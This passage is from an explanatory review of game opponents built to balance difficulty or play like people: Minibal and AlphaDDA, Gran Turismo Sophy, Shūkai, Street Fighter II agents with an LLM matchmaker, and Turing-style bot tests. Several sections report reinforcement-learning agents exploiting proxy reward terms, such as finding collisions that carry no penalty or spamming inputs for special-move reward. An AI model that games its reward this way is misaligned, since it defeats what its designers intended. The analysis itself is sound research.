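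Kubota tried to smooth this out by having 16 variants of AlphaDDA vote on each move. Against the 300-round MCTS program, voting cut the average lead at move 30 from 19.5 discs to 4.9, but individual games still varied about as much as before. The voting program also won only 35 games and lost 57, compared with 42 wins and 50 losses for AlphaDDA1.

### Minibal's two rules

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave object that tuning AlphaDDA requires many games against opponents of the right strength. Their Minibal, published in March 2026, has no parameters that need such tuning. It keeps a strong program's value function and changes only which value the program looks for.

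Like ordinary minimax, Minibal assumes that the opponent plays to win, but it replaces the program's own choice of the highest value with one of two rules:

- The nearest-zero rule picks the move whose value is closest to 0, whether it is positive or negative.
- The smallest-positive rule picks the lowest value that isn't negative. If every value is negative, it picks the one closest to 0.

Suppose a program has three moves, worth −0.1, +0.3 and +0.9. The nearest-zero rule plays the −0.1 move, the smallest-positive rule plays the +0.3 move, and minimax plays the +0.9 move. If a fourth move led to a certain draw, worth 0, both Minibal rules would choose it, because they optimize for a value close to 0 rather than for the highest value.

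The values estimate a final score, which distinguishes narrow wins from large ones. In chess, xiangqi (Chinese chess) and international draughts, the score is based on the pieces left on the board. In the other four games that Cohen-Solal and Cazenave used, it depends on how many moves the game lasts, so a narrow win in those games is presumably a late one.

For each of the seven games, they trained 40 value functions by self-play. The 20 strongest went to the balancing program. Its opponents got the 20 weakest, taken from day 20 of the 70-day training to widen the gap. Every strong function met every weak one twice, once moving first and once moving second, for 800 matches per game and 5,600 in total. The weak side played ordinary minimax with one second per move. The strong side tried times from a hundredth of a second to 20 seconds, with these results at 20 seconds:

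| Strong side's rule | Wins | Draws | Losses | Wins minus losses | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minimax | 94.8% | 3.1% | 2.1% | +92.7% | +0.59 |
| Smallest positive | 21.5% | 54.1% | 24.4% | −3.0% | −0.02 |
| Nearest zero | 1.2% | 30.1% | 69.5% | −69.0% | −0.21 |

(The win rate of 1.2% for the nearest-zero rule is probably a misprint. The row adds up to more than 100%, and a win rate of 0.5% would fit the other figures.)

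With the smallest-positive rule, a program that otherwise wins 95% of its games takes 48.5% of the points, which corresponds to a rating difference of only 10 Elo. These experiments did not include AlphaDDA, so they don't show which method balances games better.

### Why the nearest-zero rule loses

The problem comes partly from the definition, because when no draw is available, the nearest-zero rule ranks a loss by 0.1 above a win by 0.3. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave describe the resulting player as losing very often, but nearly always by a small margin.

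They suspect that the program too often chooses positions that are slightly worse for it, which gives even a weak opponent many chances to win. When the program is slightly ahead, the opponent tries to lower the position's value, and the program lets it fall towards zero. Once the value drops below zero, the opponent keeps pushing it down while the program tries to raise it. Errors in the value function therefore hurt the program more when it is behind. The smallest-positive rule keeps a small lead as a margin for error.

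Earlier programs had already failed in the same way. AlphaDDA3 lost at least 92% of its Othello games against AlphaZero and both MCTS programs. Fujita attributes this to its goal of balancing the estimate instead of winning. In one game it gave up a corner, the most valuable square in Othello because a disc there can never be flipped, and its average estimate fell from +0.83 to −0.61. It recovered in that game, but recovery is often impossible late in a game.

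Kubota also built a program in which 16 AlphaDDA variants proposed moves and the program played the one that AlphaZero's value function rated closest to zero. It lost 77% to 85% of its games against the MCTS programs. Its positions stayed nearly even until about move 20 and then steadily worsened. In a short summary of the thesis, Kubota reports that choosing the move rated closest to zero from all legal moves didn't produce even games either. Kubota suspected that AlphaZero's estimates were too inaccurate. Inaccuracy may have contributed, but Minibal's nearest-zero rule lost heavily even with the strongest value functions available.

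### Balance made of draws

More than half of the games with the smallest-positive rule ended in draws, compared with 3% for ordinary minimax. One would expect this because the rule accepts a value of exactly 0. The program won 47% of the games that weren't drawn, so those were fairly even too.

Still, an average close to zero is weak evidence of what a single opponent experiences. A program that draws every game has the same average as one that wins half and loses half. The figures for Minibal also combine seven games and, in each, 400 pairs of value functions that played each other only twice, so the average could include pairs in which one side won both times.

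The average margin can be close to zero even when one side wins most of the games. In the study by Cutting and colleagues, when the program played a board game against people and aimed for a draw, the average margin was within a tenth of a point of zero. Yet players lost 63% of these games, drew 24% and won only 13%, because the program tended to win by about a point while the players' rarer wins were larger. The designers had let the program aim slightly higher to offset the player's advantage of moving first, which may explain why it won so many of the close games.

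A designer therefore has to decide whether the margin, the share of wins, or the position throughout the game should be even. AlphaDDA1 came fairly close to an even share of wins against some opponents, but the positions were lopsided. The opponent that Cutting and colleagues used had an even margin but not an even share of wins. Minibal with the smallest-positive rule came close on both, though mostly by drawing. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave did not report how even the positions were during play.

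### Artificial defeats

A program that limits its own success may lose a game it clearly could have won. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave call this an artificial defeat, and it can make the other player feel that the program let them win.

The smallest-positive rule can produce them. Suppose the +0.9 move in the earlier example is checkmate, while the value of the +0.3 move is only an estimate. The program plays the +0.3 move. If the estimate is wrong, the program may lose, and its opponent will have seen it ignore a checkmate.

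The remedy is an exception that makes the program always play a proven win when it has one. Minibal's search proves results by following every relevant line to the end of the game, and it keeps track of which results it has proved. The exception raised the difference between wins and losses from −3.0% to +9.8%, so the program took about 55% of the points instead of 48.5%. That is still far more even than ordinary minimax, although Cohen-Solal and Cazenave report only the new difference and omit the new share of draws.

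The exception is stricter than it needs to be. A person who can't see a forced win fifteen moves ahead won't notice when the program passes it up. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave therefore suggest taking only wins that the search can prove within a limited number of moves. They don't specify the limit, which might be one or two moves for a beginner but much higher for a strong player, who would notice longer wins. Choosing it well requires some idea of the opponent's skill, which Minibal was meant to do without.

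Artificial draws may be more common. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave describe the smallest-positive rule as a way to put winning first and keeping the win small second. But their algorithm ranks 0 ahead of every positive value and treats a position as settled once it has found a certain draw, so the program would take a forced draw over a forced checkmate. It probably could have won some of the 54% of games that ended in draws, and a player who escaped from a hopeless position this way might well notice.

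### Opponents that are too weak or too strong

Cohen-Solal and Cazenave repeated the experiment with a much weaker opponent, a basic MCTS program without a value function. With 20 seconds per move, the smallest-positive rule's win rate was 38 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Ordinary minimax won every game, so the rule still made the games much closer, but they were no longer even.

One reason may be that self-play rarely produces the positions that come up against a very weak player, so the value function is less accurate there. The search also assumes good replies, so a move valued at +0.1 may leave the program far ahead if the opponent answers badly. After a few such mistakes, even the smallest positive value among the available moves may be large.

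Giving the program less time restored the balance. At one second per move, it won 27% of its games, drew 48% and lost 25%. But somebody has to choose that time, so the method again has a parameter that depends on the opponent. Adjusting the time can at least produce even games with this program, whereas ordinary minimax still won 99.6% of its games against the same opponent when limited to a hundredth of a second per move.

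Minibal also needs to be stronger than its opponent. If both sides have the same value function, the side that aims for balance is at a disadvantage because it searches for narrow results and stays closer to losing. AlphaDDA1 handles this case better because it plays to win until it gets ahead. In Connect4, it drew 96 of its 100 games against AlphaZero, won two and lost two.

### Little evidence from people

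Fujita and Kubota tested their programs only against other programs, and Cohen-Solal and Cazenave say that a proper trial with people is beyond their current means. Allie, by contrast, was tested on how closely it could match human opponents in thousands of games on Lichess. Minibal's weak opponents were minimax programs that never tire, never give up on a bad position and always play for a win. They may take advantage of a slightly worse position more reliably than a beginner would. If so, Minibal would win more often against beginners with the smallest-positive rule than it did in the experiments.

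At least one small trial has tested challenge-sensitive action selection with people. In *Challenging AI* (2019), Demediuk and colleagues combined it with MCTS in a fighting game and compared it with two other agents that tried to keep the fighters' health equal. One ran an ordinary search and then chose actions to equalize health. The other rewarded equal health during the search, as the opponent in Cutting and colleagues' later study did with the score margin. Vang (2021) summarizes the results from 31 players in *The Impact of Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment on Player Experience in Video Games*. Challenge-sensitive selection won 41% of its fights, the agent that equalized health after the search won 46%, and the agent that rewarded equal health during the search won 51%.

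All three agents came reasonably close to an even score against people. Players gave the highest average ratings for enjoyment and realism to the agent that won 46% of the time, and Vang suggests that people like a challenge but want to win slightly more than half their games. The study had only 31 players, and the agents also differed in how they chose their actions, so it can't show whether the win rate was the reason for the higher ratings.

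## Gran Turismo Sophy and Naruto Mobile, trained opponents in commercial games

AlphaDDA and Minibal have played only against other programs, but the public has played against two trained opponents in commercial games. Gran Turismo Sophy drives rival cars in Sony's racing game *Gran Turismo 7*. Shūkai fights players in *Naruto Mobile*, a game from the Chinese company Tencent with more than 100 million registered users. The developers trained both agents by reinforcement learning and rewarded them for more than winning.

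### The terms of Sophy's reward

Sony AI, Sony's research company, developed Sophy with Polyphony Digital, the studio behind Gran Turismo. They first aimed to beat the best players in the world. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that decides ten times a second how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to steer. Within a day or two of training, it lapped faster than 95% of the players in the reference data. It then trained for at least another nine days to take the last few tenths of a second off its lap times.

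The reward for each step is a weighted sum of several terms, with weights that the team tuned by hand:

- Progress: the metres gained along the centre line of the track. This counts as zero while the car is off the track.
- Passing: the metres gained on each nearby opponent, meaning any car up to 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. Metres lost count against the agent.
- Leaving the track: a penalty equal to the time spent off the track multiplied by the square of the speed.
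- Hitting a wall: the same penalty, but for time in contact with the wall.
- Tyre slip: a penalty when the tyres slide in a different direction from the one they point in.
- Any collision: a fixed penalty for touching another car, whoever is at fault.
- Rear-ending: a further penalty for hitting a car in front, which grows with the square of the difference in velocity.
- Unsporting collision: a fixed extra penalty for hitting a car from behind or from the side on a straight. It also covers any collision in a bend, unless the other car ran into the agent from behind.

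The unsporting-collision term applied only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where cars exceed 300 km/h. There the team also dropped the tyre-slip term and made the penalty for leaving the track proportional to speed rather than speed squared.

Several of these terms fix problems that other terms cause. With the progress reward alone, an agent behind a fast opponent learned to follow it, which earned plenty of reward without risking a crash. The passing term gave it a reason to overtake. If that term had counted only gains, the agent could have passed a car, dropped back and passed it again for more reward. Losses count equally, so falling back cancels the 60 metres gained in a full pass.

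The reward function has no term for finishing first. The agent also discounts future rewards by about 1% per step, so a reward 6.6 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. This may be why Sophy was weak at strategy. It took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when that left the opponent enough room to pass it back.

### Why fair driving was hard to reward

Racing's rules about contact are ambiguous, and human judges called stewards apply them case by case. A small accidental touch is usually acceptable, and the stewards' decision can depend on what happens to both cars afterwards. The agent receives only a signal from the game that two cars have touched, not who was at fault.

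Wurman and colleagues first tried to work out from the situation who was to blame for a collision and set the penalty accordingly. As their rules for blame became more accurate, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The paper doesn't explain why, but if a rule excuses some collisions, those collisions carry no penalty, and an agent that practises for tens of thousands of hours has time to find them. So the team went back to penalizing every collision, regardless of fault.

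On the Sarthe track, raising the penalty for any collision made the agent very timid, so the team added a separate penalty for unsporting collisions.

The opponents in training mattered as well as the reward. Training only against the game's slower built-in drivers made Sophy drive too aggressively, while training against aggressive drivers made it less competitive. Training against copies of itself wasn't enough either, because in racing, unlike in chess, one side's mistake can get the other side penalized. A person may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent that has never encountered this will hit them from behind and be penalized. The team trained Sophy against a mixture of earlier agents and built-in drivers.

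### The two races in 2021

On 2 July 2021, three of the world's top drivers tried to beat Sophy's lap times on an empty track, and all three failed. Four Sophy cars then raced a team of four leading Japanese drivers on three tracks and lost 86 points to 70. Since Sophy was faster when driving alone, it must have lost the points in traffic. Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Digital Trends that two weeks before the race, the team had found Sophy too aggressive.

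For the rematch on 21 October, the team enlarged the network, improved the training and the mixture of opponents, and made small changes to the rewards. Sophy won 104–52. Part of the margin came from the starting order, since the Sophy cars began in first, third, fifth and seventh place and would have won 88–68 if every car had finished where it started. Because the team made all these changes together, the result doesn't show how much the new rewards contributed.

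Sophy still didn't always drive cleanly. On the Sarthe track it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. The start there was so chaotic that the team used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. They chose the first policy because test drivers found its starts acceptable. Even so, the leading Sophy car collided with a human in the first chicane and fell to last place, though it recovered to win.

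### Sophy in Gran Turismo 7

Most players have little use for an opponent that beats champions. In November 2022 Sony AI wrote that it was training Sophy to mimic human racing more closely, including how people steer, drift and avoid penalties. Michael Spranger, Sony AI's chief operating officer, told GamesBeat that the older built-in drivers, by contrast, were intermediate drivers, too weak for people to train against.

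The first public version of Sophy was Race Together, a time-limited event in February 2023. According to Sony AI's *From Research to Deployment in One Year*, players chose between beginner, intermediate and expert levels and raced against four Sophy cars with different "performance points", the game's measure of what a car can do. TechPlugged's *Don't Miss Your Chance to Race Against Sony's AI* adds that players began with a faster car than Sophy's. This handicap shrank with each level and was gone by the final one-on-one race, in which the cars were identical.

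Later versions gave players more control over the handicap:

- Version 2.0: Sony AI (2023) announced the full release in November 2023, and Gran Turismo listed nine tracks for it.
- Version 2.1: Sony AI (2025) added Sophy to custom races on 19 tracks in March 2025. Players choose Sophy's cars, parts and tuning, and how fast its tyres wear and its fuel runs down.
- Version 3.0: Gran Turismo's *Paid DLC "Power Pack"* (2025) offers 50 races in which Sophy drives all the rival cars. The pack came out in December 2025 for the PlayStation 5 at $29.99. Difficulty varies with the car the player picks, according to Gran Turismo, and only buyers of the pack can race this version.

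Sony has not published how it trained any of the Sophy versions in Gran Turismo 7, including the rewards it used. It also has not released the share of races that players win or any measurement of whether players enjoy these versions more than the old drivers. It is unclear whether the three levels in Race Together differed only in the cars or whether Sophy drove worse at the lower ones. Sony AI writes that it trained Sophy for more "sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament", which could mean new reward terms, data from human drivers or both. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey by Luo, Li and colleagues, still cited the 2022 paper for its account of Sophy.

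### Shūkai's league

Shūkai's developers have published more about the agent they released, in *Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024). They are a different team from the one that built Allie. Naruto Mobile has more than 400 characters, each with its own skills, which makes about 160,000 possible pairings. A separate network for each character would be impractical, so one network, trained on only 50 of the characters, has to play them all.

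Training took place in a league, an arrangement that AlphaStar had used for *StarCraft II*. Three agents learn at the same time:

1. The main agent plays against stored copies of all the agents in the league and meets the ones that beat it most often.
2. The main exploiter plays against the current main agent, to find its weaknesses.
3. The league exploiter plays against all the stored copies and adds variety.

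When an agent wins 80% of its games or runs out of time, a copy of it joins the league. The main exploiter then restarts from scratch, the league exploiter does so a quarter of the time, and the main agent never does.

Zhang and colleagues gave the agents in their league different information, whereas AlphaStar's league agents all had the same kind of network. A network that received the identity of the opposing character learned the best reply to that character, but its strength fell by 36% against characters outside the training set. A network that received only numbers about its opponent, such as health and the position of an attack, stayed strong against unfamiliar characters. The team released an agent of the second kind and used the first kind as the league exploiter because it learned quickly and gave the main agent harder opponents.

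### Three styles and three levels

Shūkai's basic reward is the health the opponent loses minus the health the agent loses, with the last step of the fight counting seven times as much. (In the printed formula the two terms for the opponent's health cancel out, which must be a misprint.)

Zhang and colleagues studied records of real matches, sorted players into three types and designed a reward for each. The aggressive agent concentrates on the opponent's health and tries to win as quickly as possible. The cautious agent also tries to win but protects its own health and resources, and the balanced agent weighs all of these. They hoped the rewards would also prevent strange moves that might discourage players or reveal that the opponent was a machine. They describe the rewards in words but give no formulas or weights, so nobody else can reproduce the styles exactly.

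The rewards don't make the agent beatable, so the team also restricts its available actions, makes it decide less often so that it reacts at about human speed, and carries out each chosen action only with a certain probability. The delay and the probability define three levels. On a rating scale that runs to 2,599, beginners rated up to 600 play the weakest version, players between 600 and 999 the middle one, and players between 999 and 1,299 the strongest.

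Slow reactions are a more humanlike weakness than the random bonus Stockfish adds to bad moves, but they don't weaken an agent in every game. Wurman and colleagues retrained Sophy with a quarter-second delay, about the reaction time of a professional athlete, and it still lapped faster than any human.

### Shūkai after its release

Shūkai has played more than 500 million matches. Zhang and colleagues analysed 40 million of them and followed the agents' Elo ratings for 30 days. The beginner version's rating fell by 9%, the intermediate version's also fell, and the advanced version's rose slightly. They take the two falls as evidence that players improved.

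The falls could also mean that players had learned this particular bot's habits. Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group for this analysis because they thought human opponents would vary too much. The percentage is also hard to interpret, since only differences between ratings are meaningful. If the beginner version started at 700, a 9% fall would be 63 points, which on the usual Elo scale would lower its expected score against the same opponents from 50% to 41%.

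In a separate A/B test, in which only some players get a new feature, the share of players who kept coming back rose by 4% on average. Zhang and colleagues give no sample sizes and don't say whether the 4% means percentage points.

The styles worked to some extent. Over more than 120,000 games, the aggressive agent was less likely to open with a counterattack than the cautious one, and the balanced agent fell between them. But the agents were generally more cautious than people, made fewer errors, and timed their defensive skills more precisely. The human players in this comparison were rated at least 1,500, while Shūkai mostly plays against people rated below 1,300. These lower-rated players presumably make more errors, so Shūkai may differ more from them than from the players in the comparison.

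### Seven agents for Street Fighter II

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Player Enjoyment with a Two-Tier DRL and LLM-Based Agent System*, trained agents for *Street Fighter II* and published every weight in their rewards. The game is harder than *Naruto Mobile* because a special move requires an exact sequence of inputs within a fraction of a second, rather than a single button press. Their two-tier system combines a collection of agents with different styles and a language model that picks the player's next opponent from the collection.

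*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already described three fighting styles made this way, for agents that held their own against professional players. Wang and colleagues defined seven:

| Agent | Reward based on health | Main added terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Yes | None |
| Special move | Yes, with extra weight on damage from special moves | +10 per special move, −1 per ordinary attack |
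| Defensive | Yes | +10 per projectile, +0.02 for keeping its distance |
| Air | Yes | +0.05 for being in the air |
| Newbie | Yes | −30 per special move |
| Coward | Yes | +0.2 for keeping its distance, −15 per special move, −3 per ordinary attack |
| Key spamming | No | +2 per ordinary attack, −3 per special move |

(The text of the paper lists a projectile agent where its table of weights has the default one.)

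The newbie agent still tries to win, but the penalty discourages it from using the strongest moves. Its weakness comes from training, unlike Shūkai's. The key-spamming agent isn't trained to win. It is rewarded for pressing attack buttons and earns nothing for hurting its opponent, so it plays as a small child might.

With a reward based only on health, the new network performed 64% more special moves per round than an earlier design. With the special-move terms added to the reward, it performed 156% more than the earlier design, or about 56% more than the same network without those terms.

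### A language model as matchmaker

Before each match, the language model receives the player's win rate, current streak, use of special moves, earlier opponents and any written feedback. Its instructions are to choose an easier agent after a run of losses and a harder one after a run of wins, to vary the styles, and to aim for matches that the player wins with some effort. Wang and colleagues used a version of DeepSeek-R1 small enough to run on a laptop.

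This goes badly wrong in one of their examples. A player had won five of six matches and complained that the last one was too simple. The opponent in that match was an aggressive agent playing the sumo wrestler E. Honda, with a difficulty of 8 out of 10. The reasoning in the example answer is that the player needs a harder opponent with a different style, but the selection is the same agent and character again.

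In the user study, six people each played five matches against opponents chosen by the language model and five against opponents chosen at random from the same collection. The random condition included a wait of one to two minutes before each match because the language model needed about that long to decide. Participants answered questions on a scale from 0 to 3, and Wang and colleagues report that enjoyment was 42.73% higher with the language model. Players also found the difficulty more suitable, but they saw no more variety than with random choice.

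With so few people, a gain of that size amounts to a handful of answers moving up one step, and Wang and colleagues ran no significance test. The study also can't show whether the styles make the game more fun, because both conditions used the same seven kinds of agent. Testing that would require a comparison with agents trained only to win.

### When the agent satisfies the wrong term

All these developers write style into the reward in much the same way:

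reward = progress towards winning + w₁ × (first style term) + w₂ × (second style term) + …

A style term in the reward has to be based on something software can detect, such as a collision, a projectile or the distance between two fighters. It is only a proxy for the fairness, skill or defensive style the designer wants. A capable learner will find whatever behaviour earns the most reward, which may not be what the designer intended.

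As Wang and colleagues' special-move agent trained, it performed more special moves but also more ordinary attacks. They suspect that it never learned the exact inputs and instead repeats "down", "forward" and "punch", which sometimes produces a special move. A special move adds 10 to the reward and an ordinary attack subtracts 1, so, leaving the other terms aside, the agent gains reward overall as long as it makes fewer than ten ordinary attacks for each special move.

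The training settings may have contributed. The listed discount factor is 0.1, which would make a reward three steps away worth a thousandth of an immediate one. Unless that is a misprint, training gave the agent little incentive to learn a sequence of several inputs.

The defensive agent seems to have favored walking backwards over firing projectiles because it is easier, taking one input rather than a precise sequence. It kept noticeably further from its opponent than the default agent did, but used only slightly more projectiles, although each one earned a reward of 10.

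Training agents simply to win can produce dull opponents. When the *Street Fighter* agents trained only against copies of themselves, they ended up endlessly repeating crouching or jumping kicks. An agent trained only against the game's built-in fighters, which always react in the same way, tends to memorize a fixed series of inputs and hardly respond to its opponent. Wang and colleagues mixed the two kinds of opponent, with 70% self-play, to avoid both problems.

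Imitation, which gave Maia its style, can capture habits that no designer would think to list, but it requires recordings of the kind of play the designer wants. Zhang and colleagues didn't have enough high-quality player data, and Sony wanted an agent that drove faster than anyone it could have copied. Reward terms can also produce styles that few people have, such as fighting competently while avoiding special moves.

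In 2021 Sony dealt with the proxy problem by leaving the final choice of agent to people. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, and automatic tests of speed, skill and collisions reduced them to a shortlist. A committee then looked through the results and videos for agents that were competitive and well behaved, and test drivers raced against the finalists. The drivers' opinions counted towards the decision, so the agent that raced in October had satisfied human judges of sportsmanship, a quality the team had never managed to write as a reward.

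## Tests in which people judge whether a bot plays like a person

Sony's test drivers judged how fairly Sophy raced. Other researchers have asked judges the simpler question of whether a player is a person or a program. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this kind of test in 1950 for machines that converse in writing. The test suits action games, where move-matching accuracy is hard to apply because players steer continuously through a three-dimensional world.

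### BotPrize

BotPrize was an annual contest, first held in 2008, for bots that play the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*. In *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, Hingston (2009) describes the first contest, which he organized. Each of five judges played ten-minute matches against one bot and one person. The human opponents played for a small cash prize and had no reason to try to look human. All characters looked the same and had random names. The judges then rated both opponents on a five-step scale from "not very humanlike bot" to "human", and a bot needed the top rating from four judges to pass.

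No bot passed the test, and only three of the five people would have passed, but all five people had higher average ratings than any of the five bots. The highest-rated bot, AMIS, convinced two judges. Its programmers had built a strong player and then weakened it, so that it sometimes stood still in a fight or failed to jump out of the way. The bot with the most kills of any player, human or machine, came only eighth out of ten for human-likeness.

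Players whom the judges described in their comments as getting stuck in corners or showing little aggression were always bots. Those described as pursuing the judges aggressively, adapting to them or using good tactics were nearly always people. Skill and predictability misled the judges. One marked down a person who "ran in perfect circles". Another mistook a person for a bot because the player kept following the judge's character while it was invisible. Hingston thinks the contest software was still showing the character's name to the opponent.

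*A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) describes a 2010 test that made judging part of the game. Every player carried a special gun with one firing mode for bots and another for humans. The correct mode killed the target at once and earned 10 points, compared with 1 for an ordinary kill. The wrong mode killed the shooter and cost 10 points. Both modes looked and sounded alike to other players, and each player's gun worked only once on each opponent. Each hit counted as a vote on whether the target was human.

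### The winners in 2012

Two bots scored above 50% for humanness in the 2012 BotPrize contest. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen report in *BotPrize 2012 Champion* that MirrorBot scored 52.2% and their own bot, UT^2, scored 51.9%. The next bot scored 36%. Human players averaged only 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012).

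UT^2 moved around partly by replaying recordings of people. When it was exploring or stuck, it found a recorded human path that passed close to its position and followed it. If the path ran out or the replay failed, it picked another, and if none was available, it used an ordinary route-finding program. The recordings made it get stuck less often, and getting stuck was one of the signs that had exposed bots in 2008.

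For combat, the team used neuroevolution, a method that repeatedly varies a set of neural networks and keeps the best. It favored networks that dealt damage, avoided damage and stayed clear of walls. Without limits on accuracy, such networks evolve perfect aim, so the team made the bot, UT^2, less accurate when it moved fast or shot from far away. They also copied some irrational human habits, such as chasing an enemy out of a grudge even when it is a bad idea. UT^2 also pretended to take part in the judging.

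MirrorBot, by Mihai Polceanu, imitated other players during the match. The paper *MirrorBot* argues that this made the bot seem more human. That is plausible, since judges in the first contest had treated adapting to an opponent as a sign that a player was human.

The percentages correspond to 12 votes out of 23 for MirrorBot and 14 out of 27 for UT^2, which are too few to show that the bots played more like people than people did. The underlying rate for either bot could be anywhere from about a third to 70%. The human average is more informative, because about 60% of the votes on a human player were wrong on average, even though a wrong vote carried a heavy penalty and players had good reason to vote only when they were fairly sure. A bot could do well against such judges by avoiding the familiar signs of a bot and adding a few signs of a person.

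### Judging from video

Judging during play also divides people's attention. *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which some players concentrated on the game and others on spotting bots, which made the verdicts unreliable. Judges can watch recordings instead.

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, had people judge bots on a single skill, finding the way across a large game map to one of 16 destinations. They showed 60 employees pairs of short videos and asked which one was more likely to show a human player. Two agents had learned the task by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching the destination quickly and a penalty for falling off the map. The symbolic agent received a few numbers, such as its position and the direction of the goal. The hybrid agent also received a coarse image showing how far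 away things were.

Judges picked the human 77% of the time against the symbolic agent and 84% of the time against the hybrid one, so the symbolic agent looked slightly more human by this measure. But when judges compared the two agents directly, they favoured the hybrid, by 78% in one group and 62% in the other. The 78% group had also seen the hybrid agent in all its other comparisons. Devlin and colleagues suspect that judgements depend on what else a judge has seen. If so, a human-likeness score holds only for the set of comparisons that produced it.

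Milani and colleagues then tried to build an agent that would pass the test. They had noticed that the older agents swung the camera wildly, ran into walls and sometimes moved too slowly. They took the hybrid design, added a small penalty for each of these faults, and let the agent choose among 12 turning angles instead of 6. It still learned entirely from rewards, without recordings of people playing.

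They recruited new judges online, 50 for each older agent and 92 for the new one. The median judge picked the human in 83% of pairs with either older agent and in 50% of pairs with the new one, which is no better than guessing.

Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95% confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy includes 50%. This makes passing easier in a small study than in a large one, because fewer judges give a wider interval. When the researchers redid the analysis with random samples of 50 judges, the interval ran from 44% to 63% on average, so judges may have done slightly better than guessing. Everyone who judged the new agent also saw the same six pairs of videos, and a different six might have given a different result.

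### What judges look for

Milani and colleagues classified the reasons judges gave in 395 answers. The most common was how smoothly the character moved, which accounted for about 40% of the reasons for calling a player human and about 49% of the reasons for calling one non-human. Judges also considered whether the character seemed to know where it was going and whether it responded to its surroundings.

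The judges disagreed about what smooth movement meant. Those who were right more than 80% of the time tended to see it as human. The less accurate judges more often saw it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a program to move perfectly, but these agents were often jerky. The more accurate judges would misjudge an agent that moved more smoothly than people do.

A fault can also make a bot seem more human. The developers had trained their agent to avoid bumping into walls, but one judge thought a character that did so was human, because players get distracted and look away for a moment.

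Ambiguous wording in the question is also a problem. Judges had to say which character moved more like a human would "in the real world". In a sample of 53 answers, 11 were about how a person controls a game character and only 2 were clearly about how a person moves in real life. The other 40 could have been about either. One judge rejected a video because the character jumped from a height that would have badly injured a real person, although players do this all the time.

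Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Judges usually identified the symbolic agent and were roughly guessing about the new agent, but they reported the same median uncertainty for both. Experience with video games made no measurable difference to accuracy. Milani and colleagues suggest that this is because everyone knows what walking and running look like, and they expect experience to matter more in a full game.

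### An automatic judge

Developers can't assemble a panel of judges every time they change an agent, so Devlin and colleagues trained six kinds of network to judge instead. The networks learned from recordings labelled by whether the player was a human or an agent, without seeing any verdicts from human judges. Some were given video, some the character's positions, and others a single picture condensed from a whole recording.

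The two best networks used only positions and correctly identified 85% of new recordings. This was unexpected, since human judges work from what they see on the screen. The networks that used video had more detail to learn from and probably memorized features of the training recordings.

All six networks did badly at predicting which of the two agents people would find more human. This is a serious weakness, because a developer improving an agent needs to compare versions of it. The networks had learned only to separate people from agents, so their training gave them little basis for ranking one agent above another.

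Devlin and colleagues also advise against using such a network as a reward. An agent would learn to exploit the network's mistakes, just as the *Street Fighter* agents found easy ways to satisfy their style terms.

### Learned movement in Counter-Strike

*Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (Durst, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes MLMove, a movement model trained to imitate 123 hours of professional play in the team shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. The model covers one map and one practice mode, in which one team defends a bomb for 40 seconds while the other tries to defuse it.

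MLMove is a small transformer with 5.4 million parameters. Each token describes one player, including their position, team and whether they are alive. Eight times a second, the model assigns each player a probability for each of 97 movement commands. One command is to stand still, and the other 96 each combine one of 16 directions, one of three speeds and whether to jump. Hand-written rules handle aiming and shooting. The model takes 8 milliseconds on one processor core to move both teams, which is fast enough for a commercial game server.

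Unlike Maia, the model did worse with information about earlier moments, which made its bots less like people on three of four measures. Players usually keep doing what they were just doing, so a model given the recent past learns to repeat it and misses sudden changes.

Fifteen evaluators compared MLMove with recordings of professionals, with the game's own bots, and with RuleMove, a bot that a skilled player spent several months scripting. Nine had reached one of the game's top two ranks, and others had never played. For each of eight rounds, they watched four unlabelled overhead videos and ranked them by how well the movement matched how they expected people to move. The professionals ranked first, followed by MLMove, RuleMove and the game's own bots.

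Experts noticed that MLMove's players sometimes worked together, for example by killing an enemy who was busy fighting a teammate. They also saw players jitter back and forth or recheck places they had already cleared. This may be because the model receives only the present state of the game, with no record of where its players have looked.

Durst and colleagues also had each kind of bot play 1,430 rounds against itself and compared the results with the professionals' rounds. They used the earth mover's distance, which treats two distributions as piles of earth and measures how much earth has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Lower numbers mean closer to human play:

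| | MLMove | RuleMove | Game's own bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where players spend time | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Where they shoot from when they kill | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| How long they survive | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

MLMove is closest to the professionals on three of the four measures, which agrees with the evaluators' ranking. The game's own bots have by far the most human survival times, yet evaluators found them the least human. Bots can die when a human would but for different reasons, so matching a single distribution is weak evidence of humanlike play. The table also doesn't compare one sample of human rounds with another, so it is hard to tell how close 8.2 is to the best possible score.

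These comparisons can reveal that a behaviour is too common overall, which a judge watching 17-second clips would miss because each clip might look fine. MLMove's players, for example, survived for the full 40 seconds too often. Durst and colleagues attribute this to a cautious strategy that appears in the training matches but not in the practice-mode rounds used for testing.

### An opponent that copies the player

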